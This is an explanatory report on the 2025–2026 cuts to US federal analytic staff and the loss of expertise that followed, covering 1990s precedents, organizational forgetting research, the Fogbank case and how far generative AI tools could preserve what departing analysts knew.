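# Cuts to US Government Analysts and the Adoption of AI, 2025 to 2026

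## The federal government's own analysts before 2025

The United States federal government employs economists, statisticians, scientists and intelligence officers to inform its decisions. Many work in analytic offices, which mainly produce assessments, research or statistics for decision-makers rather than provide services or enforce laws. In 2025 the government lost about a tenth of its civilian workforce, and officials closed, shrank or reorganized several of these offices. In the same months, agencies gave their staff generative AI tools, which some officials presented as a way to do the same work with fewer people. Critics of the cuts feared that the government would lose in-house judgment, its own staff's ability to form and defend a view without relying on a contractor, vendor or AI tool.

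### Kinds of analytic office

Statistical agencies collect and publish official figures. The federal government has 13 principal ones, covering subjects such as employment, crime, health and education, according to *The Nation’s Data at Risk*, the American Statistical Association's 2024 assessment of the system. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, part of the Department of Labor, produces the Consumer Price Index, a monthly measure of inflation. The Social Security Administration uses a version of that index to set the yearly increase in benefits, so even a small error in it changes total benefit payments by a large amount.

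At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), scientists in the Office of Research and Development wrote Integrated Science Assessments, long reviews of the evidence on air pollutants such as ozone. Other EPA staff drew on those reviews when they proposed limits for each pollutant.

Intelligence assessment staffs write for a much smaller readership. The National Intelligence Council, which serves the Director of National Intelligence, drafts National Intelligence Estimates. These give the intelligence agencies' joint judgment on a question such as another country's weapons program, along with their level of confidence and any dissent. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small strategy office, looked further ahead. Its main product, the net assessment, compared American forces with a rival's over years or decades, including the weaknesses of both, and the public saw little of it.

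An advisory committee consists largely of outside experts who advise an agency under public rules set by the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, for example, recommends which vaccines Americans should get and at what age. Its members have other jobs, and staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gather much of the evidence and prepare the papers. The quality of the advice therefore depends partly on these career employees.

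### The case for in-house analysis, and the case against

Agencies buy a great deal of research, software and advice, and someone in government has to judge whether the work is any good. Federal procurement policy makes each agency responsible for filling enough positions with federal employees to keep control of work central to its mission. There is some evidence that competent staff improve results. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2019) combined records of federal contracts for services and works with measures of competence at the offices that managed them. The more competent offices had fewer delays, cost overruns and renegotiations. The study covered contract management, so its finding applies to research and forecasting only by analogy, but the analogy is fair because an office with no modelers of its own will struggle to find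 the weak assumption in a consultant's model.

A second reason is that career analysts are better placed to deliver unwelcome news, though leaders can still ignore it. A consultant may want the next contract, and a political appointee can lose the job for displeasing the president, but a career analyst is harder to fire. Some offices also have routines that make bad news harder to suppress. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, announces its release dates in advance and publishes on those dates whether or not the numbers are good for the administration.

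Analysts who have worked with the same data for years also know which sources to trust. They know which survey has a falling response rate, which foreign ministry revises its figures, and which laboratory's results other laboratories could not repeat. Much of this knowledge has not been written down. People outside government also depend on official statistics. Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, told the American Statistical Association that the return on investment in the statistical system is "enormous" because its data inform everything from interest rates to an entrepreneur's next venture, but he gave no estimate of that return.

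The first criticism of the government's analytic offices is that they duplicate one another's work. *Management Reform* (2000), Senate subcommittee testimony by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists areas with potential fragmentation and overlap. They include the federal statistical agencies, the national laboratories, and research and development facilities. GAO warned that uncoordinated programs can waste scarce funds, but it did not conclude that any particular statistical agency or laboratory was redundant. Some overlap is also useful. In the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, most of the agencies concluded that Baghdad was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, while the State Department's small intelligence bureau correctly dissented.

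The Iraq estimate also counts against the in-house analysts, since most of them got a major question wrong. Their work can be slow too. A scientific review with several rounds of outside comment may take years, and an estimate that many agencies must agree on may come after the decision it was meant to inform. Some critics say that career staff lean toward one party and that this affects which questions they study and which assumptions they make. Permanent jobs let analysts contradict a minister or a president, but they also protect analysts who are biased or idle. Salaries, laboratories and surveys cost money every year, whether or not anyone uses the results.

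### Career staff, appointees, probationers and detailees

*Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump's first year back in office* (DeSilver, 2026) counts 2,312,301 federal civilian employees in December 2024, using data from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources department. The data exclude the Postal Service, the Federal Reserve, Congress, the courts, various intelligence agencies and most of the Executive Office of the President. They also exclude Foreign Service personnel at the State Department, according to OPM's *Data sources*. Many intelligence analysts and diplomats are therefore not counted, and the total does not show how many of the remaining employees work in analytic offices.

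Most of the 2.3 million are career staff. Agencies must choose them through a fair and open process based on skills, knowledge and ability, and their positions typically continue from one president to the next. Political appointees make or advocate an administration's policy, or support those who do. According to GAO's *Personnel Practices* (2023), they generally serve at the pleasure of the administration that appointed them and lack the civil service protections of other employees. They range from cabinet members, whom the Senate must confirm, to speechwriters. The Plum Book, the government's directory of senior posts, listed more than 4,000 of them, about 1,200 of whom needed Senate confirmation.

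People sometimes move between the two groups. GAO found that from March 2016 to January 2021, agencies moved 125 current or recent appointees into permanent career positions, 38 of them without the required prior approval from OPM. That is a small number in a workforce of two million, but one well-placed official can have considerable influence in a small office.

A probationary employee is new to a position and has weaker protection against dismissal. Probation lets an agency find out whether the person is an asset before the appointment becomes final. It typically lasts one year in the competitive service, which hires through open competition, and often one or two years in the excepted service, where agencies have more freedom in hiring. *Identifying Probationers and Their Rights*, a guide by the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears federal employees' appeals, gives these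 lengths and describes the rules for dismissal. Under those rules, an agency could dismiss a competitive-service probationer for poor performance with a written notice giving the reason and the date. The employee could appeal only by alleging partisan political motives or discrimination based on marital status. A presidential order of April 2025 made those regulations inoperative and established a new rule (OPM, 2025).

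Most federal employees on probation are recent hires, but someone with long federal service can also be on probation in a new post. Employees who have completed a year of continuous service may have full appeal rights even while on probation. According to DeSilver, workers with less than two years' experience made up 16.2 percent of the federal workforce at the end of 2024, or roughly 375,000 people.

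Detailees are employees on loan. *Details and Temporary Assignments*, a personnel policy of the US Geological Survey, defines a detail as a temporary assignment in which the employee keeps the salary and entitlements of the home position and returns to it at the end. Details let a small office borrow a specialist it could not hire. The office can also lose that specialist without anyone being fired, and a headcount for the whole government will show no change.

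### The job cuts of the 1990s

The federal government had already made large cuts to its workforce in the 1990s. In March 1993 President Clinton's administration launched the National Performance Review, a task force led by Vice President Al Gore that aimed to create a government that "works better and costs less." Congress then passed the Federal Workforce Restructuring Act of 1994, which required the government to cut 272,000 full-time-equivalent positions by fiscal year 1999. The act also allowed civilian agencies to pay employees up to $25,000 to leave, according to a 1996 GAO review of these buyouts. The number of civilian employees outside the Postal Service fell from about 2.3 million in fiscal year 1990 to about 1.9 million in 1999.

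Much of that fall came at the Department of Defense after the Cold War. *Human Capital* (Hinton 2001), testimony by a GAO managing director, put the department's civilian workforce at about 1,117,000 in fiscal year 1989 and 714,000 ten years later. Defense relied mainly on retirements, voluntary departures and hiring freezes. This spared many people a forced dismissal, but the department did not control which skills it kept. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, worried in 2000 that the remaining force was merely what was "left over."

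The planners had wanted to cut overseers and keep frontline staff, so they told agencies to concentrate the cuts on managers and on budget, procurement and personnel positions. GAO later found that these positions had barely shrunk as a share of the workforce, and at some agencies the share had grown. Some agencies reported lost institutional memory and larger backlogs. Departments had also planned to replace paper-based personnel work with new computer systems and employ fewer personnel specialists. The specialists left before the systems were finished, and the agencies then struggled to reach the efficiency and service goals that had justified the plan.

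The National Weather Service tried the same idea over a longer period, with somewhat better results. In the 1980s its managers decided to use new radars, satellites and forecasters' workstations to improve forecasts and run fewer offices with fewer staff. GAO put the program on its list of high-risk federal activities in 1995 because the service lacked an overall design and had trouble developing the workstations. GAO removed it in January 2001, when the workstations were running in field offices across the country, though still without all their planned functions. The technology took well over a decade to arrive, and forecasters still operated it.

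In the same 2001 update GAO added the government's management of its own workforce to the high-risk list. Its auditors wrote that agencies had made many of the cuts without enough planning for their effect on performance, and that long hiring freezes had reduced the supply of future leaders. Several of the gaps they listed were in analysis:

- The Department of Commerce and two other trade agencies had too few experienced staff to monitor and enforce trade agreements.
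- The Immigration and Naturalization Service lacked staff for intelligence work on migrant smuggling.
- The military services had difficulty keeping intelligence analysts.

Oversight of contractors was also weak. The Department of Energy, the Department of Housing and Urban Development and the agency that ran Medicare had all had costly performance problems with contractors' work. Senator George Voinovich, who chaired the Senate subcommittee on government management, told reporters that "some agencies have hollowed out their core capabilities" (Government Executive, *Fighting for Talent*, 2001).

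GAO documented gaps after the cuts, but its evidence that the cuts caused them is weaker. Its auditors relied on agency reports and, for the decline in training, on evidence they called anecdotal. A strong economy also made recruiting harder in the late 1990s, and the military's shortage of analysts was partly a problem of pay and retention. The National Performance Review claimed about $137 billion in savings, of which $44.3 billion came from recommendations to individual agencies. GAO examined six recommendations that made up over two-thirds of the $44.3 billion and could not substantiate the claimed savings. Budget officials had credited the review with all of an expected $8.5 billion reduction at NASA, although spending caps and NASA's own reforms had also contributed.

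### Generative AI in government at the end of 2024

A generative AI tool drafts and summarizes text and answers questions using a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can state falsehoods, such as invented figures, as fluently as facts because it produces plausible wording without necessarily checking whether it is true.

Federal agencies had only begun to adopt such tools by the end of 2024. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers the inventories that 11 agencies submitted to the White House budget office. Their generative AI use cases rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, out of 1,110 AI use cases of every kind. More than half of the 282 were still documented ideas (84) or being bought or built (75). The other 123 were in testing, in operation or retired.

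Most of the planned work was office support, with about 61 percent of the entries covering internal tasks such as improving written communications, finding information, summarizing reports and tracking the status of programs. A few entries were closer to analysis. The Department of Health and Human Services had started a project to extract information from publications and identify polio outbreaks in places previously thought free of the disease. The inventories do not show how many employees used each tool or how often. They also exclude classified and other sensitive uses, as well as the Department of Defense, which is exempt from the requirement. Officials at 10 of the 12 agencies that GAO asked about obstacles, including Defense, said existing federal policy, such as data privacy rules, could hinder adoption.

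## How organizations lose what experienced staff know

### Tacit knowledge and organizational forgetting

Tacit knowledge is know-how that experienced people have not written down and often cannot fully write down. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." He gave the example of people who can ride a bicycle but cannot explain how they keep their balance. He thought that research depended on the same kind of knowledge, in the form of hunches and informed guesses, according to the introductory essay *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*. An economist also draws on tacit knowledge when they sense that a monthly figure looks wrong before they can say why.

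Some unwritten knowledge is easy to explain. An office may have no record of why it dropped a forecasting method ten years ago, but the person who made the decision could explain it in five minutes. Interviewing that person before they retire would preserve the explanation, but an interview would capture much less of an economist's sense that a figure looks wrong.

Organizational forgetting is the loss of an organization's working knowledge through departures, disuse or broken routines. Martin de Holan and Phillips (2004), in *Remembrance of Things Past?*, developed a theory of it from case studies of business alliances, when management researchers had mostly studied how organizations learn. *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, an article for managers, distinguishes accidental forgetting, which usually deprives an organization of valuable knowledge, from intentional forgetting, which can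 remove knowledge it is better off without. For example, a statistical agency that replaces a flawed survey method wants its staff to stop using the old one. Job cuts can cause both kinds at once if officials mean to end one program and also lose people other programs relied on.

### Measuring the loss

Most estimates of forgetting come from factories and shipyards, where researchers can count the hours of labor that went into each plane or ship. The standard model treats experience as a stock that shrinks every month and grows with new work:

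K(t) = λK(t−1) + new experience

Here K(t) is the stock of knowledge in month t, and λ (lambda) is the share that the organization keeps from one month to the next. If λ is 1, the organization loses no knowledge. If work stops, the share left after a year is λ¹².

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple introduced this form of the model in 1990, in a study of American shipyards during the Second World War. They concluded that knowledge decayed by about 15 to 25 percent a month, according to a passage by the writer César Hidalgo quoted in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. At the higher rate, λ is 0.75, and a yard that stopped work would keep 3 percent of its knowledge after a year.

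In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard found a much slower loss at Lockheed, which built 250 of its L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984. Output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year, which made it easier to tell learning from forgetting. Labor per plane fell to 226,000 hours at the 112th, about a sixth of what the first took, and then rose again. A model with learning alone fitted the first 112 planes well but the later ones badly. When Benkard let experience decay in the model, the squared errors fell by more than three-quarters. His preferred estimate of λ was about 0.96, which leaves 61 percent of the original stock of experience after a year.

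In the model, with λ at 0.96, a factory that finishes two planes a month settles at a stock of experience worth 50 planes, where the 4 percent it loses each month equals the two planes' worth it gains. If output halves, the stock falls toward 25, reaching about 40 after a year. Benkard estimated that doubling the stock cuts the labor per plane by 35 to 40 percent. At these rates, a plant idle for a year would need roughly 36 to 43 percent more labor for its next plane.

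*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used new data from National Archives records to account for changes in what each yard was building. Its estimated rates of forgetting were much lower than the earlier shipyard estimates and "may well be zero." Hidalgo gives Thompson's figure as 3 to 6 percent a month, so estimates vary widely even for a single industry.

| Estimate | Kept each month | Left after a year without work |
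|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, shipyards | 75–85% | 3–14% |
| Benkard, Lockheed aircraft | 96% | 61% |
| Thompson, shipyards, as Hidalgo reports it | 94–97% | 48–69% |
| Thompson, shipyards, if forgetting was zero | 100% | 100% |

The economists Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski also challenged the Lockheed result. According to *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011), they added parts shortages, strikes and grounded aircraft to the model. (Airlines sometimes took parts from unfinished planes to repair grounded ones.) These disruptions accounted for the rising costs of another airliner, the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, without any organizational forgetting. They also reduced the apparent role of forgetting at Lockheed, although the economists had to use a proxy for Lockheed's parts shortages because they had no data on them. Costs at both companies rose only slightly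 around strikes and soon returned to normal. That finding is less relevant to permanent job cuts, because strikers come back and the managers had kept working during the strikes.

### Departures and disuse

These studies measure total forgetting better than they measure the effect of people leaving. Benkard suspected that layoffs and turnover were important at Lockheed, partly because union seniority rules meant that one vacancy could lead to as many as ten workers changing jobs. An organization can lose knowledge this way even if no individual forgets anything. But he inferred the loss from the timing of production and did not follow individual workers. Argote and her colleagues had tested whether hiring and firing explained the loss in the shipyards and found no significant contribution.

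Evidence from services is closer to government work. *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (Darr, Argote and Epple) followed 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania for a year and a half. The stores' costs per pizza fell with experience, and by Benkard's account their knowledge decayed faster than Lockheed's. *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (Brachet and David, 2011) used data on ambulance companies and their staff to separate the effect of turnover from the fading of individual skill. It found that organizations forgot partly because of sizable skill decay. Keeping staff is therefore not enough if they stop practicing, which is also a concern when they hand their work to an AI tool.

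None of this gives a λ for an analytic office. Researchers can count the hours that go into a plane, but the number of reports an office publishes is a poor measure of their accuracy. A poor forecast can also go unnoticed for years, while a badly made aircraft part may fail inspection within days. Analysts write down more of their work than assembly workers do, which should slow the loss of knowledge, since a successor can at least read the last assessment and its sources. But Benkard thought that experience faded quickly at Lockheed partly because workers rarely repeated some tasks, and many analytic tasks come up even less often. For example, an economist may work through only a few recessions in a career.

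Two of Benkard's other findings probably do apply to government offices. First, experience was surprisingly specific. Workers built two versions of the L-1011 in the same plants, yet only about 70 percent of the experience from one carried over to the other. An air-pollution scientist reassigned to pesticides would presumably lose at least as much. Second, the effects of forgetting appeared late. Labor per plane reached its second peak in March 1980, when output was rising again and Lockheed had to train people for jobs that others had left. An office that has lost its specialists may likewise manage its routine work until a crisis or a new assignment requires their expertise.

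The number of people who leave is also a poor measure of the experience lost. If ten analysts have 100 years of experience among them, and one who has 30 of those years retires, the office loses 10 percent of its staff and 30 percent of its experience. The practical loss depends on how much of that person's knowledge colleagues share. About a tenth of the federal civilian workforce left in 2025, but the workforce could have lost much more or much less than a tenth of its expertise.

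### Fogbank, a material the government had to relearn

The best-known American case of organizational forgetting involves Fogbank, the code name for a classified material used in some nuclear warheads. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the warheads, began a program to refurbish the W76, a warhead the Navy carries on submarines. The program needed new Fogbank, last made in the 1980s. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained of the old production facilities.

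NNSA considered a substitute for Fogbank that was cheaper and easier to make, but the Navy preferred Fogbank because it had a record in nuclear tests. NNSA was confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before, though it had warned in its own review of an earlier warhead program that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong. In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches, and an emergency effort failed to fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead came in September 2008, a year late.

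TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarizes an account, from a 2009 issue of a Los Alamos National Laboratory journal, of an effort to make Fogbank again. Most of the original personnel were no longer available, so the new team reconstructed the process from historical records. Its Fogbank was purer than the old material and did not work as intended, because the warhead design depended on an impurity that the old process had left in but never controlled. The team had to change the process to restore the impurity. Nobody had documented the impurity's role, and the original workers were apparently unaware of it, so even careful interviews with them might not have revealed it.

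NNSA denied losing the recipe for Fogbank or the knowledge of how to make it, in a list of questions and answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). The agency conceded that retirements and departures had complicated the work, but described the other difficulties as normal when starting up a complex process. The two accounts are closer than they seem, because NNSA had enough of the recipe on paper to reconstruct a process, but following it did not at first produce usable Fogbank.

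GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million, and lost expertise was not its only cause. Solving the production problems took $22 million, developing a substitute after all took $23 million, and keeping the assembly plant ready while it waited took $24 million. GAO put much of the blame on management. NNSA had identified the missing expertise as a major risk at the start and planned two years of practice in a new facility. The facility opened about a year late, which halved the practice time, and the whole program was delayed by almost the same amount. NNSA had also interrupted work at the pilot plant to pay for other programs. When that work resumed, the staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product, which is the kind of thing people would be expected to learn by doing the job.

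A later GAO review found that NNSA also lacked the knowledge to make some other specialized materials because earlier staff had documented the recipes poorly or rarely practiced the processes, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Government watchdog finds 3 issues disrupting US nuclear modernization efforts*.

### What AI tools could preserve

AI tools can recover some of what an office loses when experienced staff leave. Much of it is still in the files, and the employees who left were the ones who knew where to look. Language models can search decades of memos, drafts and comments for the reason behind an old decision, even when the person asking does not know the right keyword. But the files must be in a form the software can read. The research library that keeps the weapons records at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2020) has tens of millions of items, including film, engineering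 drawings and microfiche. Users could search the electronic collections through a database but needed help from staff to get the physical items. Language models also cannot find information that nobody recorded, which was part of the problem with Fogbank.

Interviews can fill some of those gaps. An abandoned project, for example, often leaves few documents, but the people who worked on it remember why it failed. A colleague conducting an exit interview may have an hour and a standard list of questions. An AI interviewer could first read the employee's files, then ask why a particular laboratory's results were dropped from the 2014 review, or what went wrong with the model the office stopped using in 2019. It could do this for every departing employee at little cost, and check the answers against the documents. The method depends on employees' time and goodwill, and people who have just lost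 their jobs may be unwilling to help.

The optimists' best argument applies even to knowledge that people cannot put into words. Polanyi's cyclist cannot state the rules of balance, but machine learning does not need stated rules. A language model writes grammatical English because it has learned from examples, and most of the people who wrote those examples could not have fully explained English grammar. An office with 20 years of drafts and reviewers' corrections has a similar record of its reviewers' judgment. A statistical agency may have logs of which survey responses its staff queried and what they found. A model trained on such records could learn to flag what a veteran would have flagged, and the agency could test it on old cases kept out of the training data.

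This should work best where the same kind of decision recurs often and the agency later learns whether it was right. It is less promising for the rare cases where experience matters most, because the log may contain only a few of them, perhaps from before a change in the survey or the economy. A model trained to imitate reviewers will also copy their mistakes. If most of the analysts who wrote an office's past assessments shared a wrong assumption, as they did on Iraq's nuclear program in 2002, agreement with them is a poor test of the model.

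Better tools can also make some of the old knowledge unnecessary. When NNSA first considered a substitute for Fogbank, computer simulations could not establish that it would work the same way. By 2007 the simulations had improved enough that the agency was more confident in alternatives and started to develop one. The Fogbank team also came to understand the material better than its predecessors, because it identified the impurity. AI could speed up this kind of rediscovery by proposing explanations and analyzing test results. For Fogbank, someone still had to make the material and test it. An intelligence analyst usually cannot run an equivalent experiment, and may wait years to learn whether a judgment about a foreign government was correct.

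Working relationships are the hardest thing to hand over. An official at a foreign statistical office may tell a trusted American counterpart that next month's figures will be unreliable, but say nothing to a stranger. An AI tool can brief a successor on every past exchange with that official, which might help the successor build trust sooner, but the official still has to decide whether to confide in the new person. Colleagues inside the government who take a warning seriously because they know who is giving it also have to decide whether to trust the successor. A departing analyst can introduce the successor to these people in the last weeks on the job. An agency can scan files later, but introductions and interviews are much harder to arrange once the analyst has gone.

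## The departures of 2025 and how much expertise left

The largest departure program of 2025 paid federal employees to stop working months before they formally left. They had little time to brief a successor, and often had none because of a hiring freeze.

### The routes out of government

President Trump froze most civilian hiring on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) lists exemptions for areas such as immigration enforcement, national security and public safety. An order in February limited agencies to one new employee for every four who left, according to California Insider's *US Federal Workforce Numbers Drop to Lowest Level Since 2015*. By June 2026 the administration had extended the freeze indefinitely. An office under a freeze shrinks without layoffs as people retire or find other jobs, and no junior analysts arrive to learn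 from those who stay.

On January 28 OPM emailed almost the entire federal workforce an offer of deferred resignation. Employees who agreed to leave by September 30 could stop work and keep their pay and benefits until then, and those due to retire by the end of December could ask to stay on the payroll until they retired. Elon Musk, who then led the administration's cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), had devised a similar deal for employees at Twitter, according to Michigan Public (2025). Federal employees at first had little more than a week to decide, and many questioned whether the offer was legal. A court paused the deadline on February 6 but lifted the pause six days later because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case (Surf Wiki's *2025 U.S. federal deferred resignation program*). Many more people accepted when agencies reopened the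 offer in late March and April.

Months of paid leave are worth most to people who are about to retire or can easily find another job. Brookings' *How many people can the federal government lose before it crashes?* (2025) infers that many who left were highly skilled and confident of finding work elsewhere, though it has no direct data on their skills. At the Agricultural Research Service, about 1,200 people, or 17 percent of the staff, took the offer. One was a scientist who specialized in detecting fungal toxins in grain, according to Allwork.Space's *Historic brain drain looms for U.S. government as 154,000 federal workers exit* (2025).

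Agency heads had some say in who left because they could exempt positions they considered critical. Agencies approved about 144,000 people for deferred resignation in the first half of 2025, but GAO found that about 129,000 left under the program that year. Some employees changed their minds or left under another program, and agencies canceled some approvals to avoid critical vacancies.

In February agencies began dismissing probationary employees, after OPM had told them to identify these employees and decide whom to keep. Probationary employees are new to their posts but not always inexperienced. Christa Reynolds had spent eight years as a contractor at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) before becoming an employee there in May 2024, and NIH fired Reynolds nine months later, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *One Year After Unlawful Federal Firings, a New Survey Documents the Damage*.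 In April Trump made it easier for agencies to lose probationary employees by requiring agency heads to certify, in the last 30 days of probation, that an employee should stay, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026).

Two federal district courts ordered about 20 agencies to reinstate the probationers they had dismissed, but higher courts, including the Supreme Court, suspended those orders. In September 2025 one of the district judges, William Alsup, ruled that OPM had no authority to direct other agencies to fire their probationary employees. He ordered agencies to correct records that gave performance as the reason for dismissal, but he did not order reinstatement, partly because he believed the employees had "moved on with their lives and found new jobs." In a later survey, hundreds of the fired employees described continuing career problems, according to Federal News Network's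 *Many fired probationary employees have not ‘moved on,’ survey shows* (2026). The government's appeal of the ruling was still open in June 2026.

Agencies also used two older programs, one offering lump-sum buyouts and the other early retirement. Only long-serving employees qualify for early retirement.

The last route was the reduction in force, the formal procedure for abolishing positions. Trump told agencies in February to prepare for large ones. Seniority and veteran status usually give some employees more protection in a layoff, but they help little when an agency abolishes a whole office. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lost about 35 percent of its management analysts in 2025, mostly through layoffs and retirements, and almost none of them took deferred resignation. Haddad (2026) calculated this from OPM's personnel files in *The Federal Government Has Hired One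 Food Inspector This Year*.

A federal court in California paused large layoffs at about 20 agencies, but the Supreme Court suspended that order in July 2025, allowing the layoffs to go ahead while the lawsuit over their legality continued. On July 11 the State Department issued the first of 1,800 layoffs, according to Brookings. The administration announced over 4,000 more across the government during the October shutdown. The California court blocked these too, and in November Congress canceled them and barred new layoffs until the end of January 2026.

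### How many people left

OPM's first detailed figures, from January 2026, showed that about 322,000 people had left the federal workforce and 102,000 had joined, for a net loss of about 219,000. American University's *Safeguarding the US Federal Government Workforce*, a summary of research by Karen Baehler, uses these as the totals for 2025. But the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration’s Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency* explains that the underlying files ended in November. Later counts are higher, including the one in *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration*, by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve the federal government.

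| Count | Period | Left | Joined | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM, as American University reports it | To November 2025 | 322,000 | 102,000 | 219,000 |
| DeSilver | Calendar 2025 | 348,219 | 116,912 | 237,652 |
| GAO, 22 agencies | To January 10, 2026 | 377,722 | 127,360 | 255,971 |
| Partnership for Public Service | January 20, 2025, to January 2026 | 386,826 | 122,598 | 264,228 |
| Haddad, permanent staff only | 2025 | 317,000 | 81,000 | 235,000 |

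The figures differ partly because GAO counted employees who transferred to another agency as departures, while DeSilver left out most transfers. GAO's totals also exclude the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which did not supply data and had lost about 95 percent of its staff by January 2026.

The date a count ends matters at least as much, because many deferred resignations took effect around the new year. DeSilver found NASA 6 percent smaller at the end of December 2025 than a year earlier, while GAO found it 21 percent smaller on January 10. For the EPA, the figures were 14 and 24 percent. Deferred resignations made up 95 percent of the additional NASA departures that appeared when OPM added the January data, according to *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang 2026). Under the government-wide offer, only people about to retire could stay on the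 payroll after September, so counts that stop in November or December probably miss many of the longest-serving employees.

The official figures also lagged behind actual staffing. In March 2025 they showed a workforce only about 1 percent smaller than in September 2024, according to Federal News Network's *How the Trump administration’s workforce cuts stack up against federal employment history* (2025). Employees on paid leave were still counted, so an office could have been half empty in May but fully staffed on paper. About 65 percent of the departures that GAO counted came in the second half of the year.

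Estimates of the number of people fired vary even more. GAO counted 6,697 employees dismissed during probation, but Nonprofit Quarterly reports more than 25,000. The larger figure probably includes people whom agencies fired and then took back, while GAO counted only those whose records showed a final dismissal. American University cites a Treasury inspector general's finding that the Internal Revenue Service alone improperly dismissed 7,300 probationary employees, more than GAO's total for all 22 agencies.

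In December 2025, OPM Director Scott Kupor put the number of layoffs at 17,000. The Partnership for Public Service later counted 10,436 in OPM's own data, and GAO counted 6,331. GAO's count does not include USAID, which explains much of the gap between the two counts, since USAID and HHS accounted for 78 percent of the layoffs in the Partnership's count.

By 2026 the workforce was shrinking much more slowly. Haddad found that departures from January to August were close to their usual rate. Agencies made about 76,000 permanent hires in those months, compared with the usual 112,000, and the permanent workforce fell by about 20,000 more. OPM's *Workforce Changes* reports a net loss of 258,108 since January 20, 2025, based on data as of September 2026 that is missing some Defense Department records.

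The monthly jobs report, a separate survey of payrolls that also covers the Postal Service, shows a larger loss, of roughly 340,000 federal jobs since January 2025 (Just the News' *Federal workforce down 340,000 under Trump, nearing Clinton-era record, jobs data show*). Some of OPM's data has since become harder to check because OPM disabled public access to two of its dashboards while it reviewed how much of the underlying data people could reach (Heckman, 2026, *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information*).

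### Whether the departures were voluntary

Kupor said in December 2025 that about 317,000 employees had left that year, 92 percent voluntarily. About 24,000 departures were involuntary, 21,000 were early retirements or buyouts, and 129,000 were routine attrition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workforce’s Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025). The other 144,000 or so employees had taken deferred resignation, and the dispute over whether departures were voluntary is mostly about them. If they were not counted as voluntary, the voluntary share would be 47 percent.

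OPM spokesperson McLaurine Pinover called the program "fully voluntary, full stop" and said that hundreds of thousands had used it to leave with dignity and generous benefits. Many of those who left disagreed. In Government Executive's *OPM says 92% of fed departures this year were voluntary* (2025), a former Department of Agriculture employee described an explicit warning to accept the offer or face a layoff or relocation. Colleagues and internal messages supported this account. Employees at the department had a week to decide, during which some received as many as 20 emails urging them to accept. Managers refused one employee's request to withdraw a resignation.

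Other people left earlier than they had planned. A refugee officer told the same reporter that she would have retired within a year or two, and took the offer because of the administration's direction on refugees. KFF Health News interviewed half a dozen scientists who had quit years early because of the turmoil of 2025. These interviews show that agencies put pressure on some employees, but not how common that pressure was, since people with grievances may be more willing to talk to reporters. Personnel records list only 2,235 people as leaving in place of an involuntary action, according to GAO, but that category would not include someone who resigned because of a general threat of layoffs. An academic survey of former employees, described in IFPTE's *2026 Federal Employee Exit Survey* (2026), was under way in 2026 and may give a better estimate.

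About 193,000 employees left in 2024 and 348,000 in 2025, by DeSilver's count. If 2024 was typical, about 156,000 people, or 45 percent of those who left in 2025, would have stayed at least through the year without the administration's actions. This rough estimate doesn't show how many were coerced, since some were glad to take the money and others felt they had no choice. The Partnership for Public Service called the departures a "forced exodus," and its president, Max Stier, said the lost expertise would take decades to repair (FEDmanager's *OPM Reports 317,000 Fed Departures in 2025, DoD Largest Drop in Number*).

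The administration also argued that the workforce was too large. On its website, OPM encouraged employees to leave what it called lower productivity jobs in the public sector for more productive ones in private companies. The workforce had grown by about 218,000 from 2016 to 2024. It grew by nearly 70,000 between March and September 2023 alone, partly because Congress had funded new hiring. The cuts of 2025 brought it slightly below its 2016 size. According to Columbia Gorge News, Chris Edwards, a budget expert at the libertarian Cato Institute, estimated that the reductions save about $41 billion a year, just over 2 percent of the federal deficit.

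The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning research institute, says that by the end of 2025 the federal government employed the smallest share of American workers in records going back to the 1930s. It also notes that the president's 2026 budget proposed cutting the workforce by about 6 percent, but the workforce had already shrunk by nearly 10 percent by November 2025. The Department of Commerce was supposed to grow by 1 percent under the proposal but shrank by 14 percent.

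That comparison seriously weakens the claim that officials chose which work to give up. OPM made the claim in *Last Year’s Workforce Reductions Were Real* (2026), which says the program removed positions that agencies themselves judged suitable for cuts. Agencies did decide which positions to exempt, but employees in the other positions decided whether to leave. An agency could therefore lose its only specialist in a subject while keeping three people it could have spared.

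### Measuring the expertise that left

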